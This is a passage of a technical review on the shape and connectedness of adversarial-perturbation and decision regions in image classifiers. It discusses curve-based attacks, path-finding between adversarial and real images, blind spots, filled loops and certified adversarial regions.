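A distant control point flattens the middle of the curve. Take the ℓ∞ norm and a pixel value that δ₁ raises by ε and δ₂ lowers by ε. If the control point's value there is kε, the value on the curve before projection is

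ε · [ 1 − 2t + 2t(1 − t)k ]

This is at least ε whenever t ≤ 1 − 1/k, and projection then sets it to exactly ε. If the control value is −kε instead, the result is −ε whenever t ≥ 1/k. Between t = 1/k and t = 1 − 1/k, all such values are either ε or −ε, and the perturbation does not change with t. The next table shows how quickly this could happen on CIFAR-10 if the optimiser kept stepping in the same direction.

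| Steps in one direction | Control value | Part of the path where the perturbation is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9ε | none |
| 13 | 4.1ε | 52% |
| 20 | 6.4ε | 69% |
| 30 | 9.6ε | 79% |

The table covers pixel values where the two ends have opposite signs. Where both ends are at the same limit, the curve stays at that limit unless the optimiser reverses the sign. A reversal takes longer, but after 30 steps the value would be constant from about t = 0.12 to t = 0.88. At the maximum distance, about three quarters of the 50 test points could therefore be the same perturbation.

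For ℓ2, projection shortens the whole perturbation instead of clipping individual values, so the middle of the path is nearly, but not exactly, constant. For example, if δ_c is 33 times as long as the budget allows and at right angles to δ₁, the perturbation at t = 0.1 already points within about 8 degrees of δ_c.

The control point probably moves less than the maximum distance, because gradients can change direction between steps. In most software, a pixel value that has been clipped to its limit also passes no gradient to the optimiser, so only the sampled points near the ends of the curve would still contribute. Adam scales its steps relative to earlier gradients, which were larger, so the steps become smaller.

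The scores nevertheless suggest that δ_c went well outside the ball in the paired settings. Suppose it had stayed inside and worked as well on each image as that image's own perturbation. Suppose also that effects add linearly, that δ₁ and δ₂ have no effect on each other's images, and that an attack succeeds at a third of full strength. The strength against the second image is then 2t(1 − t) + t², which reaches a third at t = 0.18. By symmetry, the attack on the first image stops working at t = 0.82, so both attacks would succeed on only about 63% of the path. The near-perfect rates on ImageNet imply that the curve moved away from its ends much faster than that, which a distant control point would explain.

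Projecting onto the ball moves nearby points to nearby points, so the curve stays continuous even if its middle is almost a single perturbation. But in that case, most of a 95% success rate would come from one strong perturbation counted many times, rather than from a long route on which nearly every perturbation works. The informative parts of the route would be the two short stretches that lead to that perturbation.

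The samples are also furthest apart in those stretches, so a gap in the misclassification region would be easiest to miss there. With a control value at the maximum distance, neighbouring test points near the ends could differ in a single pixel value by about 0.4ε on CIFAR-10 and about 0.7ε on ImageNet.

Garipov and colleagues had considered a similar problem in weight space. They distinguished an average over evenly spaced values of t from an average over the length of the curve, which gives less weight to parts where the curve moves slowly as t changes. They optimised the first because it is easier to compute, and found that the two were very close for all their curves. They also checked that the networks along a curve were different. Combining the predictions of one end with those of a network at t = 0.4 or beyond reduced the error as much as combining the two ends. The same checks would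 be simple for perturbations. Using the code that Kim and colleagues have released, others could space the test points evenly along the projected curve and record the distance between neighbours.

The large steps may also contribute to the weak ℓ1 results on CIFAR-10. An ℓ1 budget is most effective when concentrated on a few pixel values, but Adam tends to move all the values at similar speeds. A budget of 10 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by less than one brightness step, about a tenth of what the ℓ∞ budget allows. This cannot be the full explanation, because the mismatch is even greater on ImageNet, where the curves did well.

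### Adding a reward for spread

The Bézier objective has no term that discourages the curve from bunching up around one strong perturbation. An earlier method, from *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has one. It builds solid regions of adversarial images to attack the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in an image instead of naming them. The loss is the distance between the model's internal descriptions of the original and altered images.

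Their building block is a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. It consists of every weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Because the ball is convex, a simplex with all its corners in the ball lies entirely within the budget, so points inside it need no projection.

The method builds each simplex one corner at a time. An ordinary attack supplies the first corner. Each new corner starts at the centre of the existing ones, and the optimiser moves it to increase

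(average loss at random points in the simplex) + λ · log(volume of the simplex)

The volume term pushes the corners apart, and the loss term keeps the interior adversarial. If the corners collapsed towards one point, the volume would approach zero and its logarithm would become very negative. For the second corner, there is no volume yet, so the method uses the loss alone. The best results came from four simplices with four corners each.

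Qin and colleagues compared the centre of each region with five random points inside it. On one dataset the attack's strength differed by up to about 11%, and most of the other differences were below 10%. The interior was therefore almost uniformly adversarial, at least at the points they sampled.

This is evidence that a high-loss region can be thick in several directions at once, which a single curve cannot show. But the optimiser chose the corners to keep the loss high throughout the region. Joining two perturbations that separate attacks have already found is a harder test, because neither end can move. The simplices also come from a model without class labels, so they show where the loss is high but not whether a classifier's label would be wrong throughout such a region.

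## Paths from adversarial images to ordinary images of the predicted class

A targeted attack can alter a photograph of a revolver until a network labels it "golf ball". The altered image then belongs to the network's golf-ball decision region, together with photographs of real golf balls. Researchers have tested whether a path connects it to these photographs, or whether the altered image lies in a separate part of the region, surrounded by images with other labels. Every image on such a path must get the label "golf ball", but the path has no perturbation budget, unlike a path between two perturbations of one image.

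### Searching for a path with a constant label

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, built a path-finder for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ that get the same label. It has four steps:

1. Take the midpoint of x₁ and x₂ and check its label.
2. If the midpoint has a different label, look for the smallest change that restores the label of x₁ and x₂, and apply it.
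3. Draw straight segments from x₁ to the midpoint and from the midpoint to x₂, and check the label at closely spaced points on both.
4. If any point has a different label, run the whole procedure again on each segment.

The result is a chain of straight segments. The second step is effectively a targeted attack on the midpoint, since it searches for the nearest image with a chosen label.

They tried the path-finder on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. One end of each path was always an ordinary validation image. For the other end they used three kinds of input, with 1,000 pairs for each:

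- another validation image with the same predicted label
- an image with a different predicted label, which a targeted attack had moved to the label of the first image
- random noise, which an attack had moved to that label in the same way.

Paths were found for all three kinds, with similar results on GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The altered revolver is an attacked image, so this evidence suggests that it is in the same connected region as images of real golf balls.

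The paths had about ten bends on average but were only about 0.01% longer than the straight line. This limits how far they can stray. If two images are a distance D apart and a path between them has length L, no point on the path is further from the straight line than

½ √(L² − D²)

For L = 1.0001D, the path strays from the straight line by at most about 0.7% of D. If the pixel values of two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by a third of the brightness range, the photographs are about 130 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and the path stays within about 0.9 of the line. This is less than half the ImageNet ℓ2 budget of 2, so the bends are about the size of adversarial perturbations, as expected from the way the path-finder makes them.

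The bends are small but necessary, because a straight path can leave the decision region. In one illustration, the straight path between two validation images passed through four other decision regions. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label only about 80% of the time.

The path-finder checked labels at intervals 10,000 times smaller than the distance between the two images. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledged that this is not a formal certificate, because the boundary could still cross the path between neighbouring points, but they considered the sampling conservative. In their 2017 preprint, *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, they wrote that a continuous path always exists. They softened this in the published version, writing that the evidence "hints" at it.

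A later paper, *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, studied closed loops using the same path-finder on six ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers. It used 1,000 loops per classifier, each made of four paths, for a total of 24,000 paths. For 61 of the 6,000 loops, the researchers had to substitute other images or rerun a missing output. All the endpoints were ordinary images, so the study adds no evidence about paths that start from adversarial images. Pixel values along the paths were also not required to stay within the valid range, so some of the images may not be displayable.

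### Bypassing a loss barrier

Vrabel and colleagues looked for paths on which the network stays confident. They wanted the loss for the predicted class to stay below 0.001, whereas Fawzi and colleagues had required only the right label. Their method also starts from the straight path between two images x₁ and x₂:

1. Compute the loss at 1,000 evenly spaced points and find the point b where it is highest.
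2. Lower the loss at b by gradient steps, which gives a new point b′. The steps may only move b at right angles to the line between the images, so that (b′ − b)·(x₂ − x₁) = 0.
3. Join x₁ to b′ and b′ to x₂ by straight segments, and compute the loss along both.
4. If the loss on a segment still exceeds 0.001, repeat the procedure on that segment.

The loss is low at both x₁ and x₂, so without the right-angle rule the optimiser could lower the loss by sliding b back towards either end, leaving the barrier where it was. Two penalties also keep b′ close to b and discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

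One round was usually enough for two ordinary images of the same class. Vrabel and colleagues illustrated this with GoogLeNet and two pictures of jackfruit. The images b and b′ were nearly indistinguishable, and the largest pixel difference between them was 1% to 5% of the largest pixel value in the image.

The revolver took more work. They altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet gave it a low loss as a golf ball, then tried to connect it to a real golf ball. After one round, both new segments had barriers well above 0.001. Applying the method again to each segment can bypass these barriers, but it adds bends to the path. They wrote that they had always found a low-loss path between the examples they tested, and conjectured that percolation, a theory of how randomly filled cells link up, explains why. But they described the search in detail for only one altered photograph, the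 revolver.

They hypothesise that an adversarial image lies closer to the edge of the set of confidently classified inputs because it began as an image of another class. Another of their tests is consistent with this. They generated two artificial inputs that GoogLeNet confidently labelled "golf ball", one that partly resembled a golf ball and one that contained only fine, noise-like patterns. A single round removed the barrier between them almost completely. So an unnatural appearance alone does not make an input hard to connect, although this was only one pair.

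The threshold of 0.001 does not suit every network. For recent vision transformers trained with extensive data augmentation and regularisation, the lowest loss that Vrabel and colleagues observed on validation images was about 0.05 (a probability of 0.95), so no validation image qualifies as an endpoint. They still connected such images at a higher loss, typically with three or more segments.

### Why connected images can have a high barrier between them

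Vrabel and colleagues also measured the barriers on a much larger scale, but only along straight paths. They took seven pairs of validation images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and discarded the two pairs from each class whose images differed most in loss, which left 5,000 pairs. For comparison, they built 5,000 pairs in which one image was an ordinary member of the class and the other was an image from a different class altered by a targeted attack.

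| Loss for the shared class | Two real images | Real and adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss on the path, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Highest loss on the path, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Gap, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Gap, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

Vrabel and colleagues define the gap as the highest loss on the path minus the loss at the worse end. Subtracting the mean gap from the mean highest loss gives the average loss at the worse end, which was 1.27 for real pairs and 0.63 for real–adversarial pairs. Many of these images therefore fell far short of the 0.001 standard. The gap is the fairer comparison because it subtracts the loss at the worse end. By this measure, the barrier was about five times as high for real–adversarial pairs as for real pairs on average, and eleven times as high at the median.

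The median highest losses correspond to a probability for the shared class of about 17% between two real images and about 0.25% between a real and an adversarial one. With 1,000 classes, a class at 0.25% could still be the top prediction, but a different label is very likely. The typical straight path from an altered revolver image to a real golf ball image therefore probably leaves the golf-ball region.

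Simple algebra suggests why. Write the altered revolver as k + r, where k is the original photograph and r is the perturbation, and let x₁ be the real golf ball. A fraction t of the way from the revolver to the golf ball, the image is

(1 − t)(k + r) + t x₁ = [(1 − t)k + t x₁] + (1 − t)r

The part in square brackets is an ordinary blend of the two photographs. At t = 0.3 the blend is 70% revolver, but the perturbation has lost 30% of its strength. The attack also fitted r to the pure revolver photograph, not to this blend. A blend of two real golf ball photographs has no such perturbation to weaken. When the bypass method moves b to b′, it in effect gives the blend a new perturbation.

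Two images can be connected and still have a high barrier between them, because the barrier height is measured along the straight path, whereas connectedness requires only that some path exists. Fawzi and colleagues' paths were almost straight, but in a space with 150,000 dimensions, a slight sideways movement in the right direction can change the loss enormously. The barrier height still provides information about the endpoints, and Vrabel and colleagues used it to build a detector of adversarial images.

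The two groups also set different standards for points on a path. A point where "golf ball" has a probability of 0.6 passes Fawzi and colleagues' test, but its loss of 0.51 is about 500 times the limit that Vrabel and colleagues set. A path between two images can therefore be classified as "golf ball" throughout and still need several more bends before the network is confident at every point.

### Paths traced by the Boundary Attack

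The Boundary Attack provides some evidence for such paths, although it was not designed to test connectedness. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, and it needs only the network's predicted labels. It starts from an image that already has the target label, however different it looks from the source image. It then takes small random steps toward the source, rejecting any that would lose the label. The accepted images of a successful run form a trail through one decision region, from a distant image to a near-copy of the source.

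In one example, the trail began at a photograph of a dalmatian, which the network classified correctly, and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would clearly see a cat and no trace of the dalmatian, but the network still labelled the image "dalmatian". The trail therefore joins an adversarial image to an ordinary image of the predicted class, as a path from the altered revolver to a golf ball would. The attack did not check labels between accepted images, so this evidence also comes only from sampled points.

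Brendel and colleagues tested the method on 250 ImageNet images, with randomly drawn target classes and VGG-19 as the network. The median squared change per pixel value was 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. With 150,528 values per image and brightness scaled from 0 to 1, this is an ℓ2 length of about 1.2, so at least half of the paths ended within the usual budget of 2.

The Boundary Attack can only find adversarial images connected to its starting point, so it would miss an isolated pocket close to the source. Gradient-based attacks do not have this restriction, because they start at or near the source and can take steps that cross other regions. If isolated pockets were common and lay closer to the source, gradient-based attacks should find much shorter perturbations than the Boundary Attack does. In non-targeted tests on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as short as the best from three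 gradient-based attacks. On three ImageNet networks, they were 12% to 24% longer than those of DeepFool, a gradient-based attack designed to find short perturbations. These results show little sign of such pockets, although the ImageNet difference means some may exist.

### Why these paths do not settle what happens within a budget

Suppose that adding either of two perturbations, δ₁ or δ₂, to the revolver image makes the classifier predict "golf ball", and that a path within the golf-ball region connects each altered image to the same real photo of a golf ball. Together, the two paths connect the altered images within that region. But the photo is about 130 away in the ℓ2 norm, and the perturbation budget is 2. The allowed perturbations form a ball 4 across, which can contain at most about 3% of a straight path to the photo. The rest of the path consists of images the attacker is not allowed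 to use.

A two-dimensional example shows how the answers can differ. The original image is at the origin, and the network gives the right label only where the first coordinate is between −0.3 and 0.3 and the second is below 50. Everywhere else it gives "golf ball". The golf-ball region is a connected arch, since its left and right sides join over the top. With a budget of 0.5, however, the ball contains only a small piece of each side, and any path between them that stays in the golf-ball region must go at least 50 away from the original image. The misclassification region within the ball is therefore in two parts, even though all the errors have the same label and belong to one connected decision region.

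Confining a path to part of the space can separate points that are connected in the full space. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* that two points may be connected in three dimensions but disconnected in a two-dimensional slice.

The endpoints may also lie outside the ball. Vrabel and colleagues' attack had no fixed budget, only a penalty of 0.1 times the mean squared change. A change of 0.1 in every input value would add just 0.001 to the quantity the attack minimises. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that change has an ℓ2 length of about 39, almost 20 times the standard budget.

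Whether the misclassification region is connected also depends on the size of the budget. As the budget grows from zero, the first piece of the region appears when the ball reaches the nearest error, and another appears whenever the ball reaches an error that is closer to the original image than all the errors around it. Each new piece is separate at first and may merge with others as the ball grows. In the earlier example with "dog" and "frog" half-planes, both pieces appear at a budget of d and merge at d√2. Any image with two or more such locally nearest errors therefore has a disconnected misclassification region for some range of budgets, however well connected the decision regions are.

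Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, and the runs ended at essentially two different perturbations of similar size. If both are locally nearest errors, the region of errors within a budget slightly above the size of the larger perturbation would have at least two pieces.

For undefended networks, the standard budgets are much larger than needed to cause an error. On ResNet-50, the median DeepFool perturbation in Brendel and colleagues' tests had an ℓ2 length of about 0.11, roughly one-nineteenth of the ImageNet budget. A budget that large leaves ample room for separate pieces of the error region to merge. This is consistent with the ImageNet results of Kim and colleagues, who used a different network. They optimised curves between perturbations of the same image, and every point they tested on those curves had a wrong label. Disconnected regions should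 be more common when the budget is barely large enough to cause an error, as it may be for many images after adversarial training.

Measurements of the boundary in two-dimensional slices point to the same possibility. Paiton and colleagues found that between two adversarial directions, the boundary usually stays close to the image but occasionally recedes much further. If the perturbation budget fell between these two distances, the slice would show separate pieces. The pieces might still be connected within the ball through dimensions outside the slice, so the slice cannot prove that the region is disconnected.

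Fawzi and colleagues' path-finding algorithm could test whether two perturbations are connected within a budget if it were changed to accept any wrong label and to keep each corrected midpoint inside the ball, which would keep the segments inside too. Finding a path would be good evidence that the perturbations are connected. A failed search would be harder to interpret, because the algorithm corrects each midpoint only to the nearest suitable image and could miss a route that lies further away.

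## Beyond single paths: star shapes, filled loops and certified regions

If the label stays wrong along a path between two perturbations, both belong to the same connected region. But the path is only a one-dimensional curve in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the region could still be a solid block, a narrow winding tube or a shell with a hole through it.

A set is convex if the straight segment between every pair of its points stays in the set. It is star-shaped if this holds for the segments from just one point, called a centre, to all the others. It is simply connected if it is in one piece and any closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Four plane figures show how these properties differ.

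| Figure | Convex | Star-shaped | Simply connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| disc | yes | yes | yes |
| plus sign | no | yes | yes |
| horseshoe | no | no | yes |
| ring | no | no | no |

Every convex set is star-shaped, because any of its points can serve as the centre. Every star-shaped set is simply connected, because a loop can shrink along the segments to the centre. None of these properties guarantees thickness, since even a convex set can be as thin as a needle, so that a small sideways step from any point in it leads outside.

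The earlier example with "dog" and "frog" half-planes shows that one successful path does not establish that the misclassification region is convex. With a budget of 0.5 and boundaries at d = 0.2, every point on the straight path from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5) is misclassified. However, (0.21, −0.4) gives "dog" and (−0.4, 0.21) gives "frog", while their midpoint, (−0.095, −0.095), correctly gives "cat", so the region is not convex. It is star-shaped, with a centre such as (0.3, 0.3), which lies in both half-planes.

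A third wrong class can create a hole in the misclassification region. Suppose three flat boundaries, each at distance d from the original image, face directions 120 degrees apart. They enclose the image in a triangle whose corners are at distance 2d. If the budget exceeds 2d, the misclassification region is a ring around this triangle. A path joins any two perturbations in the ring, but a loop that goes around the triangle through all three wrong labels cannot shrink to a point without crossing correctly labelled images. Adding pixels that do not affect the scores extends the triangle into a column that runs all the way through the ball, so the loop still cannot shrink to a point.

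### Mixtures of several images

In a convex decision region, every mixture of images with the same label would keep that label. Fawzi and colleagues, whose path-finder connected such images by nearly straight chains, tested this on three ImageNet networks by mixing up to eight validation images in random proportions. As noted earlier, mixtures of two kept the label 80% of the time, but this rate fell as they added more images. According to *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, the preprint of the same work, mixtures of five or more usually lost the label.

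The failures with two images are enough to rule out convexity. Larger mixtures may keep the label less often simply because they have more chances to fail. Building a mixture of five images takes four steps if they are added one at a time. If each step kept the label 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 41% of the time.

The non-convexity comes from the network's earlier layers. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) includes a short proof that each class occupies a convex region in the space of inputs to the last layer. The scores are linear there, so a class that has the highest score at two points also has it at every point on the straight line between them. The earlier layers bend straight lines between images, so the proof does not guarantee convex regions in pixel space.

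The ImageNet results of Kim and colleagues suggest a similar pattern for perturbations of a single image. Their perturbations seemed to work at about a third of full strength. An equal mixture of k perturbations includes each at 1/k of its strength, so mixtures of two should succeed. Mixtures of four or more should often fail unless the perturbations reinforce each other, for instance by raising the score of the same wrong class.

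### Star-like sets and Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for straight paths that leave a photograph in many directions without reducing the network's confidence in its original label. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image of another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in the label "goose" high.

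If x is the current image, x_t the target and g the gradient of the loss for the goose class, each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the remaining difference, Δ = x_t − x.
2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along the gradient, leaving Δ⊥ = Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g.
3. Move x by 0.01 Δ⊥.
4. Add a small correction that lowers the loss for the goose class, limited to 0.002 per pixel value.
5. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its value for the source image.

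A small move perpendicular to the gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged, just as a walker following a contour line stays at the same height. Requiring moves to be perpendicular rules out only one of about 150,000 directions, so it limits movement very little. The correction offsets the error that builds up because the contour is curved.

After 400 iterations on ImageNet, the result looked like the terrier, but a standard ResNet-50 still labelled it "goose" with high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues call such images blind spots. They found them for about 1,000 source images, each paired with five random targets from other classes.

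The route to a blind spot is almost straight. In a separate test, the root-mean-square difference from the target, a photograph of a terrier, was 0.141 after 100 iterations, then 0.052, 0.019 and 0.008 after 200, 300 and 400. Moving straight towards the target by 1% of the remaining distance at each iteration would shrink 0.141 to 0.052, 0.019 and 0.007. The final image is therefore roughly 98% terrier and 2% goose, plus a faint perturbation. It is close to an ordinary adversarial image of the terrier, but its ℓ2 distance from the photograph is about 3, somewhat above the usual ImageNet limit of 2.

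The straight segment from the goose to the blind spot also kept the goose label. For the standard ResNet-50, the average confidence along such segments was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the source images. The confidence drops rapidly if a segment continues even slightly past the blind spot.

Ordinary targeted attacks gave the opposite result. Balasubramanian and colleagues joined 1,000 pairs of real and attacked images with the same predicted label, and the median confidence fell almost to zero between them. This agrees with the high barriers that Vrabel and colleagues measured between real and adversarial images. With both ordinary attacks and Level Set Traversal, the segment runs from a real member of a class to an altered image of something else. The results probably differ because an ordinary attack fits its perturbation to one image, whereas Level Set Traversal makes corrections on many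 blends of source and target, and some of these corrections remain in the final image.

Together, these two results rule out a strict star shape centred on the typical images tested. Attacked images belong to the same high-confidence set as the blind spots, but a straight segment from a typical real image to an attacked image leaves that set. The paper therefore describes a star-like substructure, with a real image at the centre and a long limb towards each target.

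To find out what lies between the limbs, the researchers sampled triangles with corners at the source image and two blind spots. The table's "confident share" is the part of the triangle where confidence in the source class is at most 0.1 below its value for the source image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

| Network | Source image | Straight paths, mean | Triangles, mean | Confident share |
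|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 79% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S transformer, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 67% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S transformer, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, standard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, TRADES | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 99% |

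The standard ResNet-50's region has deep notches between its limbs. Halfway between two blind spots, the image is a blend of, for example, a terrier and a meerkat, with each perturbation at half strength and little of the goose visible. The 51% figure overstates how often the network is confident between the limbs, because it includes points on the limbs themselves. An evenly spaced triangular grid of 66 points, the number used on ImageNet, has 21 points on the two sides that meet at the source. If the network was confident at all 21, it was confident at only about 28% of the others. The same calculation gives about 69% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

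The notches are also shallower near the source. When the researchers stopped after 100 iterations, well short of the targets, the confident share for the standard ResNet-50 was 88%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large, visible changes, far beyond the budget used in training. The ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 results support this, but the transformer's confident share fell from 67% to 43%. Part of the contrast also comes from the measure, because the adversarially trained networks are less confident about the source images, which lowers the confidence that the rest of the triangle has to reach. On CIFAR-10, their blind spots also stopped further from the targets, so the triangles did not reach as far.

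### Filling a loop with a surface

A region can contain a path between any two of its points and still have a hole. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, by Arjhun Swaminathan and Mete Akgün, tests for holes by trying to stretch a surface across a loop. If the whole surface has the same label, the loop can shrink to a point across it, and any two routes that together make up the loop can gradually turn into each other.

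Each loop, which joins four ordinary images by four same-label paths, stays fixed while the algorithm builds the surface:

1. Blend the four corner images to make an initial four-sided patch.
2. Check the labels on a grid of points across the patch, and accept it if they are all correct.
3. Otherwise, divide the patch into four smaller ones.
4. Where a new interior corner has a different label, move it slightly with a targeted attack until it has the right one.
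5. Repeat for each new patch, up to 14 levels of division.

The algorithm also accepts a patch without checking its interior if all four corners have the right label and lie within half a brightness step of each other, averaged over the whole image on the usual 255-step scale. If any patch reaches the last level without passing either test, the loop counts as unresolved.

Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 6,000 loops on the six ImageNet classifiers. Between 6.5% and 41.5% of the initial patches passed without division, depending on the network. The rest needed repairs, and the average surface had between about 4,500 and 24,000 patches. Division never went deeper than level 10.

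They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. An untrained network with random weights gives nearly every image the same label, so they subtracted each class's average score to vary the labels. They filled all 2,000 loops on the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 on the adjusted random ones. On average, 82% of the initial patch had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the random ones.

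The 643 unresolved loops do not prove that random networks have holes. A surface filling a loop might exist but need finer patches, or it might bulge so far from the initial patch that small repairs would be unlikely to find it. The adjustment also creates a different classifier from the original random network, so training may not be the only reason for the gap.

A control with a known hole shows that the method can fail when it should. The region was a ring in two dimensions, extended unchanged through 3,070 others. A loop around a hole with a radius of 12 grey levels left 14,732 patches unresolved, while a loop that did not go around the hole passed at the first patch. The method detected every tested hole with a radius of at least half a grey level. It missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less and accepted surfaces that crossed them.

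Half a grey level is a coarse limit for adversarial perturbations. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.76, roughly seven times the median DeepFool perturbation for ResNet-50 given earlier. An accepted patch could therefore contain wrongly labelled points, although most directions across a patch are not adversarial. Dense checks of two finished surfaces found the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points, all in patches accepted because of their size. With a limit of an eighth of a grey level, the algorithm still filled 118 of 121 loops, and repairs failed on the other three.

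These loops have no perturbation budget, so they do not rule out a ring like the one in the three-class example. Researchers could look for such a ring by running the algorithm on loops of perturbations of one image, accepting any wrong label and keeping every corner inside the ball.

### Regions proved to be adversarial

All the tests so far check a finite number of points, but in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) proved that every point in certain regions is adversarial. For changes to pixel values, their basic regions are boxes, in which each value varies independently within its own range. Each box lies inside an ℓ∞ ball around the original image, and the classifier gives every point in it the same wrong label. Boxes are convex, so the straight path between any two points in a certified box keeps that label.

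The proof relies on a verifier, a program that follows the whole box through the network. Wherever a unit such as ReLU bends, the verifier encloses its output between straight lines. For each rival class k, this produces a linear function that never exceeds the wrong class's lead over that rival:

a·x + b ≤ z_wrong(x) − z_k(x) for every x in the box

A linear function reaches its lowest value over the box at a corner, which can be found with simple arithmetic. If that value is positive for every rival class, the classifier predicts the wrong class everywhere in the box. If it is negative for any rival, the test is inconclusive, because the linear bounds may be too loose.

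PARADE, a method from Dimitrov and colleagues, fits a box around thousands of successful attacks with the same wrong label, then tries to certify the box with the verifier. If the proof fails, a linear program narrows the ranges of individual pixel values just enough to raise the lowest bound, while keeping the total width as large as possible. The bounds are usually tighter on a smaller box, so a few rounds of narrowing can produce a proof.

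The tests of PARADE covered three MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks, using the first 100 test images of each dataset and budgets at which the attacks succeeded only some of the time. The attacks found 194 combinations of an image and a wrong label. For 193 of these combinations, PARADE certified a box containing more than 1,000 adversarial images. Narrowing all the ranges by the same amount succeeded for only 141.

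On the largest network, the median box contained about 10^573 adversarial images, a count that depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Each of an image's 3,072 values could change by at most 0.008, about two brightness steps either way. That gives each value up to five possible levels, so the ball holds up to about 10^2147 images. If the box count uses the same levels, the box allows only about 1.5 levels per value, as a geometric average. The box is still thick in many directions at once, which no path can show. This network had adversarial training, unlike those in the path tests of Kim and colleagues.

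A certified box does not necessarily connect two perturbations that an attacker has already found. Narrowing the box may have excluded either of them, and boxes with different wrong labels cannot overlap. A chain of boxes could still link a "dog" perturbation to a "frog" one if each box only had to guarantee that a particular wrong label outscores the correct label, "cat". A box where "dog" outscores "cat" throughout can overlap one where "frog" does, and every point in either box has a wrong label.

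Another experiment by Dimitrov and colleagues shows that random sampling can miss small parts of a region where few or no points are adversarial. For an MNIST network, they built 24 regions of rotated, rescaled and sheared images in which at least 90% of sampled points were adversarial (95.5% on average). They then sampled only the corner nearest the original image, a box a tenth as wide in each of the three dimensions. In 14 of the 24 regions, fewer than half the sampled points in this corner were adversarial, and in nine of those 14, none were. The corner is a thousandth of each region's volume, so random samples of the whole region would rarely land there.

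The largest network that Dimitrov and colleagues certified had six layers and about 62,000 units, and they wrote that certification did not yet scale to ImageNet. Proofs also usually assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this difference. Verifiers can also contain errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) explains that a single counterexample inside a supposedly certified region is enough to reveal one.

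Later methods combine many certified pieces. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two collections of flat-sided pieces to approximate the set of inputs that produce a chosen output. One collection lies wholly inside the set, and the other covers it. The simplest test was a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units that assigns positions to parking spaces. An exact method took about 53 minutes on average to map the inputs for one space, while *PREMAP* took about a second to build an inner collection covering 94.5% of them. Exact mapping quickly becomes impossible for larger networks, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

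If an outer approximation of the misclassification region splits into separate pieces, and two of them each contain a real adversarial perturbation, no path of adversarial perturbations within the budget can join those two. A failed path search cannot establish this, because a path may exist that the search did not find.

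## Why connecting paths exist

Searches for a path between two adversarial perturbations of the same image have usually succeeded so far on undefended networks. Proposed explanations draw on how networks divide the input space, the statistics of high-dimensional grids, and the width of a network's layers. Researchers have proved parts of each, but not all of them apply within a perturbation budget.

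### Polytopes with shared faces

For any input, each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off. The inputs that share one on–off pattern form a polytope, a convex region with flat faces. Inside a polytope, each score is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, explain that this structure includes convolutional networks as a special case and can reproduce the layer-skipping connections of residual networks. The description therefore fits the ResNet-18 that Kim and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10, but not their ImageNet vision transformer, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

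Kim and colleagues use polytopes to suggest why their paths exist:

1. If two perturbations lie in the same polytope, the straight path between them stays in it. They are connected if the path also stays in the misclassified part.
2. Neighbouring polytopes share a face, and the scores are continuous across it. If a point on the face has a wrong label, nearby points on both sides tend to have one too.
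3. Repeating this from one polytope to the next could build up a large connected region of errors.

They present this as a geometric intuition, not a formal proof, but the second step can be made rigorous. As noted earlier, a wrong class that is strictly ahead at one point stays ahead in a small ball around it. Around a point on the face, this ball extends into both polytopes.

In the first step, the straight path is guaranteed to stay among misclassified points only if the same wrong class outscores the true class, "cat", at both ends. Within one polytope, the points where "dog" outscores "cat" form a convex set, and so do the points where "frog" does. But the union of these sets need not be convex, or even connected, as the earlier example of a flat slab with a wrong class on each side shows.

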